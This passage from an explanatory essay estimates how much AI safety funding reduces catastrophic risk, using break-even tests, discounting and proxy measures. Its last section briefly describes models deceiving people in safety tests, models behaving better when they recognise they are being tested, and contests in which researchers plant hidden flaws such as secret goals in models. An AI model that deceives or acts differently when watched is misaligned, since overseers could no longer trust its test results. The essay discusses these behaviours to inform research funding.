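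The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened without the research, and the answer probably varies with the kind of research. Work on making models more helpful has obvious commercial value. Tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon have much less, so they are less likely to speed up AI development.

We can at least estimate how much acceleration would cancel a safety gain. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median for 2100 was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Research that made rapid progress one percentage point more likely, at the expense of slow progress, would therefore add

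$$0.01 \times (10\% - 2\%) = 0.08 \text{ percentage points}$$

or 8 basis points of risk. An increase of only an eighth of a percentage point would cancel a safety gain of one basis point.

This probably overstates the harm. Rapid progress might coincide with other dangers, such as weak regulation, that research does not cause. A single project is also unlikely to change the speed of the whole industry by even an eighth of a percentage point. But one basis point is such a small gain that a tiny side effect is enough to reverse it.

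Funders already have to judge whether a grant would do more good than harm. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly pays for work on AI risk, this year consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disagreed on that question. Some of those disagreements may have been about political campaigns rather than research.

### What an explicit estimate can still do

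Funders still have reason to write their estimates down. A reader found the mistaken 0.75 percent in the student's career calculator because the student had published the number. If the student had announced only that alignment research was a poor career choice, nobody could have traced the mistake.

Estimates are also useful for comparing projects that depend on the same unknown. Suppose two workshops each cost $100,000, and one leads to 5 extra years of research on a topic while the other leads to 10. Nobody knows how much a year of that research reduces risk, but the second workshop is better as long as the research reduces risk at all.

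The comparison fails if the projects produce results at different times. With the Center for AI Safety's discount of 20 percent a year, one year of research today is worth as much as 6 years of research done eight years from now. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, it is worth only 0.23 years of that later research. A funder choosing between professors and undergraduates therefore has to consider timing.

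A funder can also ask how small an effect would be enough. If a programme costs $C$, protects $N$ people and each life is worth $v$, it covers its cost when the fall in extinction risk is at least

$$\frac{C}{N \times v}$$

Suppose funders doubled this year's $1.85 billion. If we count only the lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, the extra spending would need to lower the risk by about 0.005 basis points, or 1 in 1.8 million, to justify its cost.

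A donor should use a harder test, because the same money could do good elsewhere. At $4,000 a life, the price used in the career calculator, GiveWell's top charities could save about 460,000 people with $1.85 billion. To save as many of the world's 8 billion people on average, the safety work would have to lower the risk by 0.6 basis points, or about 1 in 17,000. (The charities could probably not spend that much without the cost per life rising, so the real hurdle is somewhat lower.)

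On the logarithmic curve, doubling this year's spending removes 1.8 basis points of risk and passes both tests. On Jones's curve, it removes 0.002 basis points and fails both. The calculation therefore can't determine whether the doubling passes, but people can use it to replace the original question with an easier one, about what fraction of the risk the money would remove. Many people who couldn't choose between 1 and 10 basis points would have an opinion about that fraction. Someone who accepts the experts' 3 percent risk has to decide whether doubling funding for a year would remove at least 1/500 of it. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the fraction is about 1/66.

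Extra spending that might increase the risk needs a larger potential benefit to pass the donor's test. If the spending has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only a fifth of that amount. The amount would have to be about 3 basis points to pass.

Break-even tests are also a useful check on confident claims. Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly how much to spend on AI risk, but that the right amount was far more than the world spends now. He assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove 50 percent of the removable risk. With his curve, his 1 percent risk and the full ten years of cost included, that figure would have to be about 80 percent for even the first dollar to cover its cost.

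### Measuring something else

Medical researchers often measure something they expect to predict the outcome they care about. For example, they accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug works, because earlier trials showed that people whose blood pressure fell had fewer strokes. Alignment researchers have several such measures, but no trials that connect them to catastrophes.

| Measure | What researchers can observe | What they would still have to know |
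|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | How often a model deceives people or breaks rules | Whether dangerous failures resemble those in the tests |
| Use by developers | Which companies use a method, and when they started | Whether the method works on more capable models |
| Smaller accidents | Deaths and damage caused by AI | Whether the same causes lead to catastrophes |
| Planted flaws | How often researchers find a flaw that someone hid in a model | Whether real flaws are as easy to find |

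Safety tests give quick results, but the same result can correspond to very different reductions in risk. Suppose a new training method cuts the share of tests in which a model deceives people from 10 percent to 1 percent, and every developer adopts it. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and half of it comes from the kind of deception that the tests detect, the method removes 225 basis points of risk. If only a hundredth of the risk comes from such deception, it removes 4.5. The test result may also be too optimistic, since developers can train a model to do well on a known test and some models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

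Developers' use of a method is a better sign that the research changed something, especially if they had not planned to do similar work. But companies prefer methods that are cheap or that improve their products, so measuring use favours the research they had most reason to do themselves. Risk also may not fall in proportion to the number of companies that use a method, because one careless developer might cause a catastrophe.

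Smaller AI accidents are the closest equivalent to the deaths that medical researchers count, and some will probably happen. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If research prevented such accidents, the lives saved would be a benefit in themselves, and economists could value them in the usual way. It is less clear whether preventing small accidents would also reduce the risk of larger disasters. Some of the forecasters expected early accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules. If they are right, research that prevented small accidents without fixing their underlying cause could leave the world less prepared for a large one.

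Researchers at least know the right answer when the flaws are planted. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, such as a secret goal, and another team tries to find it. The organisers can then compare methods by how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Manifund mentions that Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, is running a contest between opposing teams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If one method finds 80 percent of planted flaws and another finds 40 percent for the same money, a funder has good reason to prefer the first. The funder would still not know how many basis points of risk that method removes, because people can only plant the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.
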